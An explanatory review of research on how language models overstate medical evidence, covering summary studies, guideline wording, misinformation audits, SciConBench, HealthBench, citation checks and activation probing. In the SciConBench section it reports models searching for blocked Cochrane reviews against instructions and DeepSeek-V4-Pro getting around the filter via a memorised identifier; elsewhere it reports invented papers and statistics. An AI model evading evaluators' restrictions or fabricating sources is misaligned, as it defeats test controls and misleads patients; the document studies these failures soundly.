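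Unwarranted advice is probably the most dangerous of the three marks, but it was rare, at least in the older models, for which Peters and Chin-Yee give a breakdown. They found 51 shifts to a generic, 41 to the present tense and 5 to advice in GPT-4 Turbo's summaries of all 200 abstracts with the simple request. That model's totals therefore mostly reflect grammar. Grammar also varies between fields. Leading medical journals prefer the past tense for results, while almost all of the general science abstracts already broke at least one of the rules the models were supposed to follow.

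Peters and Chin-Yee accept much of this. They call generalisation an essential part of science when the evidence supports it, and grant that generics can make research easier to follow. But they reply that they were testing whether summaries were faithful to the original texts, without judging whether the texts' own claims were justified. They hold that when someone asks only for a summary, any change of scope is a fault. The original researchers may have chosen a narrow wording because they had no evidence for a wider one, and the reader of the summary cannot tell. Peters told Live Science that a generalisation can seem benign, or even helpful, until you realise that it has changed the meaning of the research.

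That answer works well for summaries but not for questions. Someone who asks whether dulaglutide works isn't asking for a faithful summary of one abstract, and a model that knows of several other trials may be right to make a broader claim than any one of them supports. A later paper, *Generics in science communication* (2026), found that models rated scientific conclusions more highly than experts or laypeople did. It allows that the higher ratings may sometimes be appropriate, since DeepSeek-V3.1 often justified its ratings by citing related findings or established knowledge.

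The table above shows how often models changed the scope of a text, so it can't serve as an error rate for medical answers. A measure of harm would have to distinguish dropping the past tense from leaving out a dose.

### Rewriting by 2026 models

All ten of those models are now out of date. The study closest to a repeat on newer models is *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), but it measured how certain a text sounds, not how broadly its claims apply. *From 'May' to 'Is'* used 397 sentences reporting scientific findings in various fields and 800 sentences from radiology reports. Models had to paraphrase each sentence, rewrite a finding as the *New York Times* might report it, or simplify a radiology sentence for a patient.

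In one case, a radiologist wrote that extra space behind a patient's breastbone might be due to chronic lung disease, among other possibilities. Qwen3, a small model, rewrote this to say that the disease was the cause. A doctor who relied on the new version might start treating a disease that nobody had diagnosed.

Belem and colleagues used GPT-5.4 mini to judge which of two versions expressed the main finding with more certainty, because judging thousands of pairs by hand would have taken too long. They didn't tell the model which version was the original. They checked its judgments against those of 129 people, who agreed with one another only weakly. The model's judgments were closer to the group's average than a typical person's were, which makes it usable for judging a fairly imprecise quality.

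Five small or medium-sized models changed the certainty of between 38% and 64% of the scientific findings they paraphrased. Most of them raised it one and a half to two times as often as they lowered it. When they wrote in news style, they changed it in up to 75% of sentences. According to the same judge, news stories written by people about these findings changed the certainty in only 24% of cases, though the journalists had more context and different aims.

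Results were less uniform for larger models from three companies. The table shows the share of sentences that each model made more certain and the share it made less certain.

| Model | News style: more certain | News style: less certain | Radiology: more certain | Radiology: less certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 31% | 16% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 24% | 17% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 20% | 16% | 3% |

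GPT-5.4 understated scientific findings twice as often as it overstated them when it wrote in news style, but it clearly overstated them more often when it paraphrased radiology sentences. So even this one study doesn't show that models exaggerate in general. Larger models didn't reliably do better. The largest Claude model changed fewer news sentences than the smallest one, while the largest GPT model changed slightly more.

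Belem and colleagues also gave the smaller models whole documents, which is closer to what Peters and Chin-Yee did. In 500 academic abstracts, the models changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. Nobody has checked the judge against people on texts of that length, so these figures are less reliable. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased radiology sentences once, it made 20% of them more certain, and this rose to 40% by the fifth time it had rewritten its own version. Text on the internet increasingly passes through several models before anyone reads it, so this increase could matter more than the rate for a single summary.

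Two results conflict with what Peters and Chin-Yee found. Always choosing the most likely word (a temperature of zero) made distortion more common in every model, mostly toward greater certainty. An instruction not to add unsupported content, which resembles the accuracy prompt, slightly reduced distortion. The two teams measured different things in different models, so both may be right, but a temperature of zero can't be recommended as a general fix. An explicit instruction to preserve certainty made increases and decreases in certainty about equally common, but about 40% of the rewritten sentences still changed in certainty.

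### Claims that go beyond the source

Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, tested the content of summaries by having GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise 200 clinical trials for doctors, patients and insurers deciding what to cover. The instructions told each model to use only the trial record and to state when data were missing. The study partly addresses the point that different readers need different summaries, because Williams judged each summary by what its audience needed and still expected all of them to stay within the data.

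The summaries averaged 1.55 for unsupported claims, the lowest of six scores, on a scale where 3 means fully faithful, 2 a minor problem and 1 a clear violation. They averaged 2.73 for reporting statistics. The models seem to have reported statistical significance fairly well but added remarks that the record didn't support. However, one person scored only 51 of the 1,800 summaries, and the average doesn't measure how misleading the remarks were.

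Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, took 40 computer science research questions from papers that had just passed peer review and asked some of the most capable models available, including GPT-6 Astra, whether anyone had already studied them. The models could search earlier papers but not the ones that answered the questions, so each question was still open in the literature they could search.

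One question was whether a language model could use a handful of someone's past decisions to predict what personal information they would share. GPT-6 Sol replied, "Yes—substantially", and cited a study that had used much more of each user's history and had tested other privacy settings. Like the dulaglutide summary, this answer overgeneralises, but it does so by applying a finding to a new question rather than by restating it too broadly.

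Models often overstated what earlier papers had shown. When a model described a paper as answering the question, or as falling short in only one important respect, an independent check contradicted that description in 34 of 43 cases. Only 8% of GPT-6 Astra's answers stated plainly that the question was open. More often, its answers acknowledged that the question was open but described earlier work as having answered most of it. These questions were hard because closely related papers nearly always existed. A model would have less opportunity to make this mistake if asked about a treatment that researchers have tested directly.

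Models differ in how strictly they rate evidence. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared models with experts at reading papers on how microbes may cause cancer. Where the ratings differed, Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to rate the evidence as slightly stronger than the experts did, and GPT-5 as slightly weaker.

### Firm advice from weak recommendations

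A model can also give the right advice too firmly, as GPT-5.2 did in a study by Maida and colleagues. They wrote a short patient case for each of the 59 statements in four European guidelines on bowel cancer and polyps. In December 2025 they asked the model for the most appropriate management under current guidelines. Three specialists then judged whether each answer agreed with the guideline, and whether its wording suited the strength of the recommendation and the quality of the evidence.

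| Guideline statements | Right content | Suitable wording |
|---|---|---|
| All 59 | 54 (91.5%) | 44 (74.6%) |
| 44 strong recommendations | 40 (90.9%) | 38 (86.4%) |
| 15 weak recommendations | 14 (93.3%) | 5 (33.3%) |
| 41 with high- or moderate-quality evidence | 38 (92.7%) | 37 (90.2%) |
| 18 with low-quality evidence | 16 (88.9%) | 8 (44.4%) |

GPT-5.2 reproduced the content of both weak and strong recommendations accurately enough to score very well on a test of content alone. But it usually worded the weak ones as though they were strong, for example by writing that a doctor "should" do something the panel had only suggested.

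The exact figures are uncertain. With only 15 weak recommendations, the true rate of suitable wording could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 58%. The wording counts are also slightly inconsistent, since the rows for strong and weak recommendations total 43 and those for evidence quality total 45. A discrepancy of one statement wouldn't change the pattern.

The design has larger limits. Maida and colleagues tested one model and collected one answer to each question, though the same model can word its answer differently the next time. The three specialists, who co-wrote the paper, knew how strong each recommendation was when they judged the wording. They agreed almost perfectly, but someone who knows that a recommendation is weak may be quicker to judge "should" too firm.

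The single yes-or-no score for wording also combines the strength of a recommendation with the certainty of the evidence, which GRADE rates separately. Ten of the strong recommendations rested on low-quality evidence, and for those, readers can't tell from the score whether GPT-5.2 misjudged how firm the advice was or how certain the effect was.

Maida and colleagues then asked all the questions again, telling GPT-5.2 to consider the strength of the recommendation and the quality of the evidence and to adjust its wording accordingly. The number of suitably worded answers rose from 44 to 56 (94.9%), and content improved slightly, to 57. This prompt probably worked much better than the accuracy prompt because it specified what to convey. The result also shows that GPT-5.2 could word its answers suitably but often didn't by default. However, few patients would think to add such an instruction,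 and they would need to know already that recommendations vary in strength.

### Health questions designed to mislead

Tiller, Marcon and colleagues (2026) audited five chatbots in *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation*, published in *BMJ Open*. In February 2025, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek 50 questions each about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts in each field rated the answers. They found 49.6% of the 250 answers problematic, including 19.6% of the total that were highly problematic.

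According to *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, a press release from the journal's publisher, BMJ Group, an answer was problematic if following it without professional guidance could plausibly lead someone to ineffective treatment or harm. The raters considered accuracy, completeness and whether the chatbot had presented scientific and unscientific claims as equals. An answer could therefore be rated problematic without overgeneralising.

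The chatbots also faced questions that Tiller and colleagues had written to push them towards misinformation. According to The Nightly's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope*, one question asked how much raw milk to drink, which assumes that drinking it is a good idea. People do ask such questions, and a chatbot ought to correct the assumption. But Tiller and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may have overstated how common problematic answers are, and that caveat isn't in the press release's headline.

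Models did much worse on open questions, which typically asked for a list, than on closed ones, which often had one right answer. Open questions accounted for 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. The answer to a closed question such as whether vaccines cause autism is stated the same way in thousands of places, whereas a request for the best supplements invites a model to fill a list regardless of the evidence.

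The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition and athletic performance. Both of the weaker subjects have many small trials and a lot of supplement advertising, so the result fits the idea that models do worst when the evidence is partial. The audit can't confirm this because it didn't grade the evidence behind each question. Answers contained few caveats, and the chatbots refused only two of 250 questions.

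Human summaries of the audit contain the same kind of mistake. BMJ Group's press release states that 29 of Grok's 50 answers (58%) were highly problematic. ScienceAlert reported that 58% had any problem, which fits much better with the modest excess of highly problematic answers that Tiller and colleagues report for Grok. The Nightly wrote that one in five of the wrong answers was dangerous, but the figure was one in five of all the answers.

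Newer chatbots asked ordinary questions have done better. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* (2026) tested four of them on a wrist injury. Eight of the 44 answers contained something inaccurate or misleading, four from Copilot and four from Gemini 3.5 Flash. ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity made no such errors, and no answer was potentially harmful. This was a small study of one injury, and it checked facts more than the scope of claims, but it suggests that half of all answers is too high an estimate for today's chatbots.

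For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions included civic subjects such as voter ID and asylum support, so the study gives no rate for medical answers. Many of the answers were accurate, but several models gave rules that hold in one part of the United Kingdom as if they held in all of it. A model makes the same mistake when it applies the results of a trial in older adults to everyone.

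### What would settle the rate

Averaging these percentages would be meaningless because one team counted verbs, another firm wording and a third potentially harmful answers. The studies do agree that most models widen or strengthen claims more often than they weaken them, though GPT-5.4 shows that this isn't inevitable. They also agree that fluent, correct answers can still be unsuitably worded. Maida and colleagues found that overstatement was concentrated where the evidence or the recommendation was weak, which is where readers most need a warning.

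None of this shows how often a current chatbot claims more than the research supports when asked an ordinary question about a treatment, which is what a patient would want to know. A study could measure this using questions that people have actually asked, limited to those for which a recent systematic review has graded the evidence. It would include as many questions with strong evidence as with weak, because a model that hedged everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The researchers would put each question to the public versions of several chatbots, with web search on, and repeat it on different days.

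Raters would then mark the people, dose, outcome and duration each claim covers, and any advice it gives. They would record verb tense separately so that readers could ignore it. Raters shouldn't know which model wrote an answer, and those judging how firm the wording sounds shouldn't know the grade of the evidence either, which would remove the main weakness in the work of Maida and colleagues. Doctors should answer the same questions under the same conditions, since a model that overstated 20% of the time would be worse than doctors who did so 5% of the time but better than doctors who did so 30% of the time.

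The study would also need to be much larger. With 300 questions on weak evidence, an observed rate of one-third would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. The results would need to come out quickly, too. The *BMJ Open* audit appeared 14 months after the chatbots answered its questions, by which time most people were using newer models. Researchers could repeat the test within days of each new release by using an automated judge to grade the answers and checking a sample of its grades against those of human raters.

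## What an answer should be scored against

The score that a doctor or an automated judge gives a model's medical answer can depend heavily on the standard they compare it with. For example, a marker who compared the decision-based answer about magnesium with a review of the trials would find little of its advice in the review, but a doctor marking it for usefulness would probably score it highly.

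Researchers have used five main yardsticks, and most of them favour one of the three views.

| Yardstick | What the marker checks | What the marker can miss | View it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source text | Whether a summary claims more than the original | An original that already claims too much | Graded wording, loosely |
| A graded guideline | Whether the advice and its firmness match the panel's | Circumstances the panel didn't consider | Graded wording |
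| An expert review's conclusion | Whether each fact matches the review | The value of true facts the review leaves out | Graded wording |
| A physicians' checklist | Whether the answer does what physicians think it should | A checklist that misjudges the evidence | Serving the decision |
| The papers the model cites | Whether they exist and support the claim | Better studies the model didn't cite | None in particular |

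Peters and Chin-Yee used source texts as the standard, and Maida and colleagues used guidelines. Source texts are easier to apply, but a model that copies an exaggerated abstract gets a perfect score. A graded guideline avoids that problem. Guideline panels also consider what patients value, so a guideline can partly serve the decision-based view, at least for a typical patient.

None of the five yardsticks suits the view that a model should give calibrated probabilities. To calculate a Brier score, researchers need to know which claims turned out to be true, and a yardstick that describes today's evidence doesn't include that information.

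### How SciConBench works

*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) describes SciConBench, a test built at Princeton University. It scores answers against expert reviews from Cochrane, which are also the source of its questions. There were 9,107 of these reviews at the start of 2026 and 9,214 by October.

A language model turns each review's stated objective into a question, such as "What are the benefits and risks of drug treatment before surgery for fibroids?" The reviewers' conclusion is the reference answer. Two medical students checked 100 of the questions and judged 92% of them faithful to the review's objective.

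The model being tested then searches the web and writes a paragraph in reply. Without a filter, it could find the review and copy its conclusion. Jung wrote on a Princeton blog that models searched for the Cochrane reviews even when instructed not to. The team therefore filters every search to remove Cochrane's pages, other pages that mention the review, and search results published after it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got around an early version of the filter by requesting a review from another database, using an identifier it had memorised. The team then blocked that method.

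Next, a language model splits the answer into single facts, and another compares each fact with the review and labels it. A fact is "supported" if it matches the review in content, scope and certainty. It is "contradicted" if it conflicts with the review or overstates it, for example by overgeneralising. All other facts, including any the review doesn't mention, are "not supported".

Precision measures how well the answer's facts hold up against the review:

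precision = share of facts supported × (1 − share of facts contradicted)

Recall is the share of the facts in the reviewers' conclusion that the answer covers. F1 combines the two measures and is high only when both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose Cochrane had reviewed magnesium for sleep and a model's answer contained 20 facts. Ten match the review. Two overstate it, for example by saying that magnesium "improves" sleep where the review says it "may". The other eight are true but aren't in the review. They cover how magnesium acts on nerve cells, what it costs and who should avoid it. The answer's precision is 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45. If it also covers four of the ten facts in the reviewers' conclusion, its recall is 0.40 and its F1 is about 0.42.

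Correcting both overstatements would raise the model's F1 to 0.48, but leaving them in and deleting the eight true facts would raise it to 0.51. Those facts include the mechanism, the price and the risks, which supporters of the other two views most want in an answer.

### What the SciConBench scores show

Jung and colleagues first tested eight systems on 268 reviews published after those systems' training data ended. With the reviews blocked, OpenAI's o3-deep-research had the highest F1, 0.337. It scored 0.508 when it could find the reviews, and every other system also did better. The blocked score measures how well a model can work out a conclusion from the underlying studies, but a patient is served just as well by a chatbot that finds the right Cochrane review and reports it accurately.

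The SciConBench team also tests the latest model from each of seven labs every month and posts the results on a public dashboard. In the September 2026 results, included in Jung and colleagues' paper, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411 with the reviews blocked, and the other six models scored between 0.299 and 0.324. These scores come from a different set of 185 reviews, some from as early as July 2025, so the newer models may have seen a few of them in training. The improvement over 0.337 is probably real, but these differences make its size uncertain.

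Claude Opus 5.5 covered more of the reviewers' points than any of the other six models (recall 0.481), but it also had the lowest precision (0.264) because it added a lot that the judge couldn't find in the reviews. Its F1 of 0.312 doesn't distinguish between additions that were errors and additions that were useful background.

The team also tested tools that people already use, without blocking anything. OpenEvidence, a search tool for clinicians, had the highest F1 score, at 0.522, but 50.8% of its conclusions contained at least one claim that contradicted the Cochrane review, compared with 56.3% for Google's AI Overviews and 59.0% for its AI Mode. The questions explicitly asked for the strengths, limitations and uncertainty of the evidence, so they called for more care than users' questions usually do.

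The 50.8% sounds worse than it is because OpenEvidence's answers were long, with nearly 30 facts each. Only 3.0% of those facts contradicted a review. If each fact had an independent 3% chance of contradicting a review, about 60% of answers that long would contain at least one contradiction. A poor system can score well on this measure by giving short answers. DR Tulu, a small research model, had the lowest F1 with the reviews blocked (0.145) but also the smallest share of answers with a contradiction (44.8%).

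Some of the contradictions are serious. Gemini 3 Pro wrote that "high-quality evidence" showed that the DASH diet, an eating plan for lowering blood pressure, was a powerful way to prevent cardiovascular disease. The Cochrane reviewers had found its effect on heart attacks, strokes and deaths inconclusive, with low or very low certainty. Jung and colleagues also read 20 model logs and found faulty reasoning about the evidence in 18 of them. In some cases the model had the right review and still turned "very uncertain" evidence into a claim that the treatment worked.

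Other examples are less clear. o3-deep-research wrote that large trials had found no significant benefit from early open surgery for a type of bleeding in the brain. According to the Cochrane review, surgery to remove the clot may improve recovery and reduce deaths. Jung and colleagues present this as a model getting the direction of an effect wrong. But the model's statement was about early open surgery and the review's was about clot removal in general, so both could be true. The model may have left out newer or less invasive operations, which would be a serious omission but not an error about the direction of an effect.

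### Why a good answer could score badly

Models lose precision mostly by stating facts that aren't in the review. When o3-deep-research worked with the reviews blocked, 45.0% of its facts matched the review, 6.3% contradicted it and 48.7% did neither. Some of the last group were probably made up, since the logs include precise statistics that appeared in none of the sources the model had found. Others were probably true, but the scoring method treats both kinds the same.

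The automated judge also reads only the review's abstract and plain-language summary, because many full reviews are behind a paywall. A model can therefore lose marks for a correct detail that appears only in the review's main text. The judge can also be too literal. In one case, a model wrote that antibiotics don't shorten symptoms in children with acute sinus infections, and the judge marked this as unsupported because the review used different medical terms. Both doctors who checked the claim accepted it.

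Doctors often disagreed with each other too. Two of them labelled 129 facts for precision, using the full reviews, and gave the same label 69% of the time (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed more often on recall, at 83%, with a kappa of 0.66. The automated judge agreed with each doctor about as often as the doctors agreed with each other, so replacing it with a single doctor wouldn't make the scores much more reliable. The check is weakest for contradictions, the most alarming part of the results, because only 19 of the 129 facts counted as contradicted after a third doctor settled the disagreements.

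It is also hard to know what a good score would be. Jung and colleagues submitted the reviewers' own conclusions as answers to 100 of the questions, and these answers scored 0.95, so the scoring method does give a high score to a copy of the reference answer. But a second team of experts might stress different outcomes or add useful background, and nobody has measured how its answer would score. Without that comparison, we can't read 0.411 as "41% as good as an expert".

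SciConBench is most useful for comparing models with one another and for finding overstatements that a person can then check. The new reviews it adds each month could also help supporters of calibrated probabilities. Researchers could ask a model how likely a forthcoming review is to find a benefit, then score the estimate when the review comes out. Many reviews would be inconclusive, but a few hundred clear results would be enough for a rough check of calibration.

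### HealthBench and the physicians' checklist

OpenAI's HealthBench scores answers against what the user needs in each of 5,000 realistic health conversations, which end where the model has to reply. Physicians wrote a separate checklist for each conversation, with 48,562 criteria in total, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Some criteria add points for things the answer should do, and others subtract points for things it shouldn't. A language model decides which criteria the answer meets.

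Inspect Evals' guide *HealthBench* illustrates the test's scoring with a woman who is afraid of starting insulin. An answer gets 5 points for explaining why she needs insulin, 7 for safety monitoring, 6 for addressing her fear of needles and 4 for telling her to consult her doctor about the dose. It loses 8 points for inventing clinical information and 2 for being too technical. An answer that earns all 22 available points but also invents clinical information ends up with 14, or 64%.

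Some scoring methods let an answer's good points make up for a bad one, even if the bad one would have misled the patient. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which describes a Chinese test built on 2,500 clinical cases, contrasts such scoring with its own method, in which an answer has to meet enough of the criteria together to pass.

A checklist can reward things that a Cochrane review would never contain, such as asking about kidney disease before recommending magnesium. This makes it the natural way to score answers under the decision-based view. But it also tends to reward length, because each extra point can add to the score. Inspect Evals lists a score of 0.13 for physicians who wrote answers without AI, while OpenAI's o3 scored 0.60 in the company's original test. Doctors who answer briefly would lose points even if patients were happy with their answers.

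About a fifth of the conversations (1,071) belong to a theme called "responding under uncertainty", which Inspect Evals describes as covering ambiguous symptoms and changing medical knowledge. *Linking Knowledge to Care* (2026) lists the same conversations as "Hedging".

A good test of hedging should penalise needless hedges as well as missing ones. HealthBench's labels make this possible. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that physicians agreed on the type of uncertainty in each of 711 prompts. Some prompts had reducible uncertainty, because the user had left something out or phrased the question ambiguously. Some had only irreducible uncertainty, because medicine had no clear answer. The rest had none. A model should usually ask a question in the first case, hedge in the second and answer plainly in the third.

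Partial evidence would normally count as irreducible uncertainty, but the labels don't show how strong the evidence is. A treatment with moderate-certainty evidence could get the same label as one with very low-certainty evidence, and a checklist might accept "may help" for both. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) would be stricter. It gives 2 points out of 5 to an answer that only tells the user to see a doctor, and 3 to one that names the source of the doubt. An answer can get full marks only if it separates established, probable, possible and unresolved conclusions. The marker would still have to know which conclusions belonged in which group.

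Borgohain and Mariathas also found that physicians disagreed about whether an answer met a criterion in 22.5% of cases overall and in 19.2% of cases about hedging, the lowest rate of any theme. Missing information more than doubled the odds of disagreement, but irreducible medical uncertainty made no difference. This suggests that doctors can mark answers to unsettled questions as consistently as answers to settled ones. However, they were applying criteria that other physicians had already written, and two doctors can agree that an answer meets an outdated criterion.

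Recent scores on the uncertainty theme are scarce and hard to compare. *Does the Citation Matter?* (October 2026) tested Google's AI Overviews on 821 conversations from this theme. The overviews earned 47.1% of the available points for accuracy and completeness, more than on any other theme except emergencies. Of the 625 overviews whose checklists included a penalty for inaccurate or harmful content, 27.5% contained some. Because the study scored only accuracy and completeness, an overview could do well without hedging appropriately.

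In November, *MedPsy* (2026) reported 76.33 out of 100 on this theme for a small medical model designed to run on ordinary devices, and 61.00 on a harder set of questions. These scores don't show that the small model handles uncertainty better than Google does, because *MedPsy* used a different automated grader and counted more kinds of criteria. The grader alone may matter a good deal, since o3 scored 0.505 when Inspect Evals ran HealthBench on 250 conversations with a cheaper grader.

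When OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 Instant, it combined several health tests into one score, so the announcement doesn't show how well the model handled uncertainty. The company also uses physicians' feedback both to shape ChatGPT's answers and to write the criteria for scoring them. That is a sensible way to build a product, but a rising score may partly mean that the model has learned what these particular physicians like.

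### Checking the papers a model cites

An answer can also be scored against the model's own citations, which a determined reader can check. In *Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models*, Ahmed, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 17 causal claims, such as "chronic peripheral venous insufficiency causes chronic non-pressure foot ulcers". The claims came from research on people with diabetes who kept returning to emergency departments. Four clinicians had judged 11 of the claims true and 6 false.

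Each model had to answer whether published evidence supported the claim. If the answer was yes, the model had to give the three strongest papers, each with a link, the exact abstract and a supporting quotation. Two people then checked whether each paper existed and what it contained.

Ahmed and colleagues report that between 11% and 58% of the papers were real, depending on the model. Their own table gives a wider range, because none of Mistral's 46 papers existed. Even a real paper often failed to support the claim:

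| Model | Correct verdicts out of 17 | Papers cited | Real papers | Papers that supported the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12 | 48 | 28 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12 | 48 | 26 | 18 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 46 | 17 | 9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 14 | 42 | 6 | 1 |
| Mistral | 12 | 46 | 0 | 0 |

Llama 4 Maverick gave the most correct verdicts, but only one paper it cited supported any of them. A reader would have greatly underestimated its accuracy by checking only its citations, or trusted it far too much by checking only its verdicts.

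Most of these models judged 12 of the 17 claims correctly, only one more than a model would get by saying yes to every claim. None of them rejected more than three of the six false claims. When a model rejects so few false claims, its yes is weak evidence that a claim is true.

This study was small and tested models that are now old, several of which answered from memory without searching the web. Current chatbots that search before answering should invent fewer papers, though we can't tell from this study how many fewer. Checking citations still wouldn't solve the main problem, because a real paper can support a claim weakly. A model could write "magnesium helps you fall asleep 17 minutes sooner", cite the 2021 review correctly, and pass every check that Ahmed and colleagues made. The marker would also have to check how certain the finding is and whether the model ignored better trials.

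### Questions that differ only in the strength of the evidence

None of these measures directly tests whether a model hedges because the evidence is weak. A model might write "may help" about a supplement because supplement articles usually say so, and "reduces" about a heart drug because cardiologists write confidently. In the study by Maida and colleagues, GPT-5.2 worded its answers much better for guideline statements with good evidence, but those statements also differed from the others in subject and in the treatments they covered, so the evidence may not explain the difference.

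Researchers could separate these explanations with pairs of questions that differ only in the strength of the evidence. Suppose a user asks about an invented migraine drug and pastes in a summary of the research. In one version, four well-run trials with 3,000 patients found that the drug prevented two migraine days a month. In the other, one trial with 40 patients found the same average benefit. If a model's answers depend on the evidence, its answer should sound more certain in the first version.

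Scoring answers in pairs matters because an ordinary average can fail to show that a model never changes its wording. Suppose there are 100 pairs of questions, each with one question where the evidence is strong and "reduces" is right, and one where it is weak and "may reduce" is right. A model that always writes "may reduce" gets 100 of the 200 answers right, and so does a model that always writes "reduces". A model that picks between them at random also gets 100 right on average. If a pair counts only when both answers are right, the two models that never change their wording score 0 out of 100, and the random one scores about 25. A model that follows the evidence could score close to 100.

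The same design can show which of the three views a model's answers come closest to, if the researchers also vary the mechanism and the costs:

| What differs within the pair | Graded wording | Calibrated probability | Serving the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and quality of the trials | Firmer wording for better trials | A higher probability for better trials | New advice if the change crosses the person's threshold |
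| Whether good laboratory evidence supports the drug | The same wording | A higher probability with the laboratory evidence | New advice if the change crosses the person's threshold |
| Price and side effects | The same wording about the benefit | The same probability of benefit | Possibly different advice |

The bottom row would catch an easily overlooked mistake, in which a model describes a drug's benefits as less certain simply because the drug is dangerous. The advice should be more cautious when a drug is dangerous, but the danger doesn't change the evidence of benefit.

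Questions about invented drugs test how a model uses evidence included in the prompt. Most people don't include any, so researchers would also need pairs of real findings to test how a model answers from memory or after a search. Cochrane's findings on compression stockings would make a good pair because they concern the same stockings on similar travellers, but the evidence is much stronger for preventing clots than for reducing swelling. Its findings on probiotics would make a worse pair because the benefit is both larger and better supported in young children, so a model could change its wording for either reason.

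A few control pairs should differ only in something irrelevant, such as the drug's name, to show how much a model's wording varies by chance. Researchers should ask the two questions in each pair in separate conversations, because a model that sees both versions together can easily infer what is being tested.

The results would show whether a model's hedges contain information about the evidence. If they don't, a reader might as well ignore them. But a model could pass by writing "certainly" for the strong evidence and "almost certainly" for the weak, so a graded review would still be needed to determine how firmly each version should be worded.

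## Whether models know how strong the evidence is

A model that writes "magnesium improves sleep" may overstate the evidence either because nothing inside it distinguishes well-supported claims from poorly supported ones, or because it has that information but leaves it out of the sentence. In the first case, the model has to get the information from somewhere else, while in the second it only needs to put it into words.

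### Reading evidence grades from a model's activations

*The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) tested whether models know how strong the evidence for a medical claim is. It used 22 open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect, with between 0.6 billion and 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Twelve were general models, six had extra medical training and four had learned to reason step by step. The test used 20,611 medical claims from public databases, each graded high, moderate, low or very low for the strength of its evidence.

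Each layer of a model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word it processes. Tayebi Arasteh gave the models one claim at a time and recorded the activations at the end of each claim. A linear estimator, or probe, then predicted the grade from these activations by multiplying each one by a weight and adding up the results to get a score for each grade. Tayebi Arasteh fitted the weights on 14,425 claims, used another 3,093 to choose the best layer, and tested the probe on a final 3,093.

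The main measure was the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). When one claim has a low grade and another doesn't, the estimator should score the first as more likely to have a low grade. The AUROC is the percentage of such pairs that it ranks correctly, so guessing gives 50 and a perfect ranking gives 100. Averaged over the four grades, the median model scored 71.8, and all 22 models scored between 69.5 and 75.7.

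Tayebi Arasteh also asked the models to grade the same claims in words. Six gave unusable replies, for example by choosing one grade almost every time. The other 16 picked the right grade for a median of 22.2% of claims, slightly less than the 25% expected by chance. Showing the models eight graded examples didn't help. The estimator was correct about 47% of the time.

That gap of 25 percentage points makes the estimator look better than it was. Of the 3,093 test claims, 1,501 had a low grade, so answering "low" every time would have been right 48.5% of the time and beaten the typical estimator. The estimator could learn how common each grade was from thousands of graded claims, whereas the models had seen eight at most.

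A fairer comparison is how well each set of grades follows the true order from very low to high. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, the estimator's median was 0.34. The models' stated grades scored −0.03 without examples and 0.08 with them. The activations therefore contained some information about the grades that was almost entirely missing from the models' replies.

### What the estimator was reading

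Tayebi Arasteh's own checks count against concluding from this result that the models know how strong the evidence is and don't say so. A program that only counted words and short strings of letters, without a language model, reached an AUROC of 78.9, higher than the estimator reached with any of the 22 models. Combining the activations with these counts gave worse predictions than the counts alone. After Tayebi Arasteh allowed for wording, the correlation between the estimator's scores and the true grades fell to 0.11 and was not statistically significant in any model.

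Claims with different grades tended to come from different sources, which is probably why their wording revealed their grades. Trialstreamer, an automated database of trial reports, supplied 19,870 of the claims. Software had scored each trial's risk of bias, and Tayebi Arasteh used that score to grade the trials as moderate, low or very low, so no Trialstreamer claim could have a high grade. About three-quarters of the high-grade claims were once-standard practices that trials later overturned, with the grade they seemed to deserve at the time. An estimator could therefore do fairly well just by recognising each database's phrasing. When Tayebi Arasteh trained and tested it within a single source, the median AUROC fell to 59.9.

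The estimator also failed when the grading system changed. The grades came from three systems, and an estimator trained on two of them scored 52.0 on the third, about the same as guessing. On medical topics missing from its training, the estimator scored 58.0 overall, ranging from 39 for excessive alcohol use to 100 for cardiovascular disease. The very high scores came from topics whose claims shared a source and a pattern of grades.

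The smallest model had the highest AUROC, and the models trained to reason had the lowest on average. The opposite would be more likely if the estimator were detecting medical understanding, which is another reason to doubt that it does. Tayebi Arasteh suggests that small models stay closer to surface features of the text, which a simple estimator can detect.

These labels also make it hard to interpret the inaccurate grades the models stated. Most claims were single sentences about what one trial found, but the grade depended on how well researchers had run that trial, which the sentence usually wouldn't reveal. An experienced reviewer would probably struggle with the same task, and the study had no human graders for comparison. GRADE panels rate the whole body of evidence for an outcome rather than one trial at a time. A model that failed this test might still grade evidence well if given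 the full papers.

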